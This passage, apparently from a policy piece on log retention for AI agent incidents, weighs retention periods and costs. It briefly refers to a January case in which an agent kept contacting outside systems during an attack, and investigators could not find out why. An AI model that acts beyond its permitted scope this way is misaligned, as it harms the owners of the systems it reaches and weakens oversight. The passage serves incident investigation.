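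The retention periods are a judgement, and a company should extend them if it learns that its incidents take longer to discover. The schedule would cost more to run than a single deletion date, and a small business might have to buy it as a service. In the January case, investigators would at least have a list of the outside systems the agent contacted, so they could warn the owners, but they could not restart the model from the middle of the attack to find out why it kept going.
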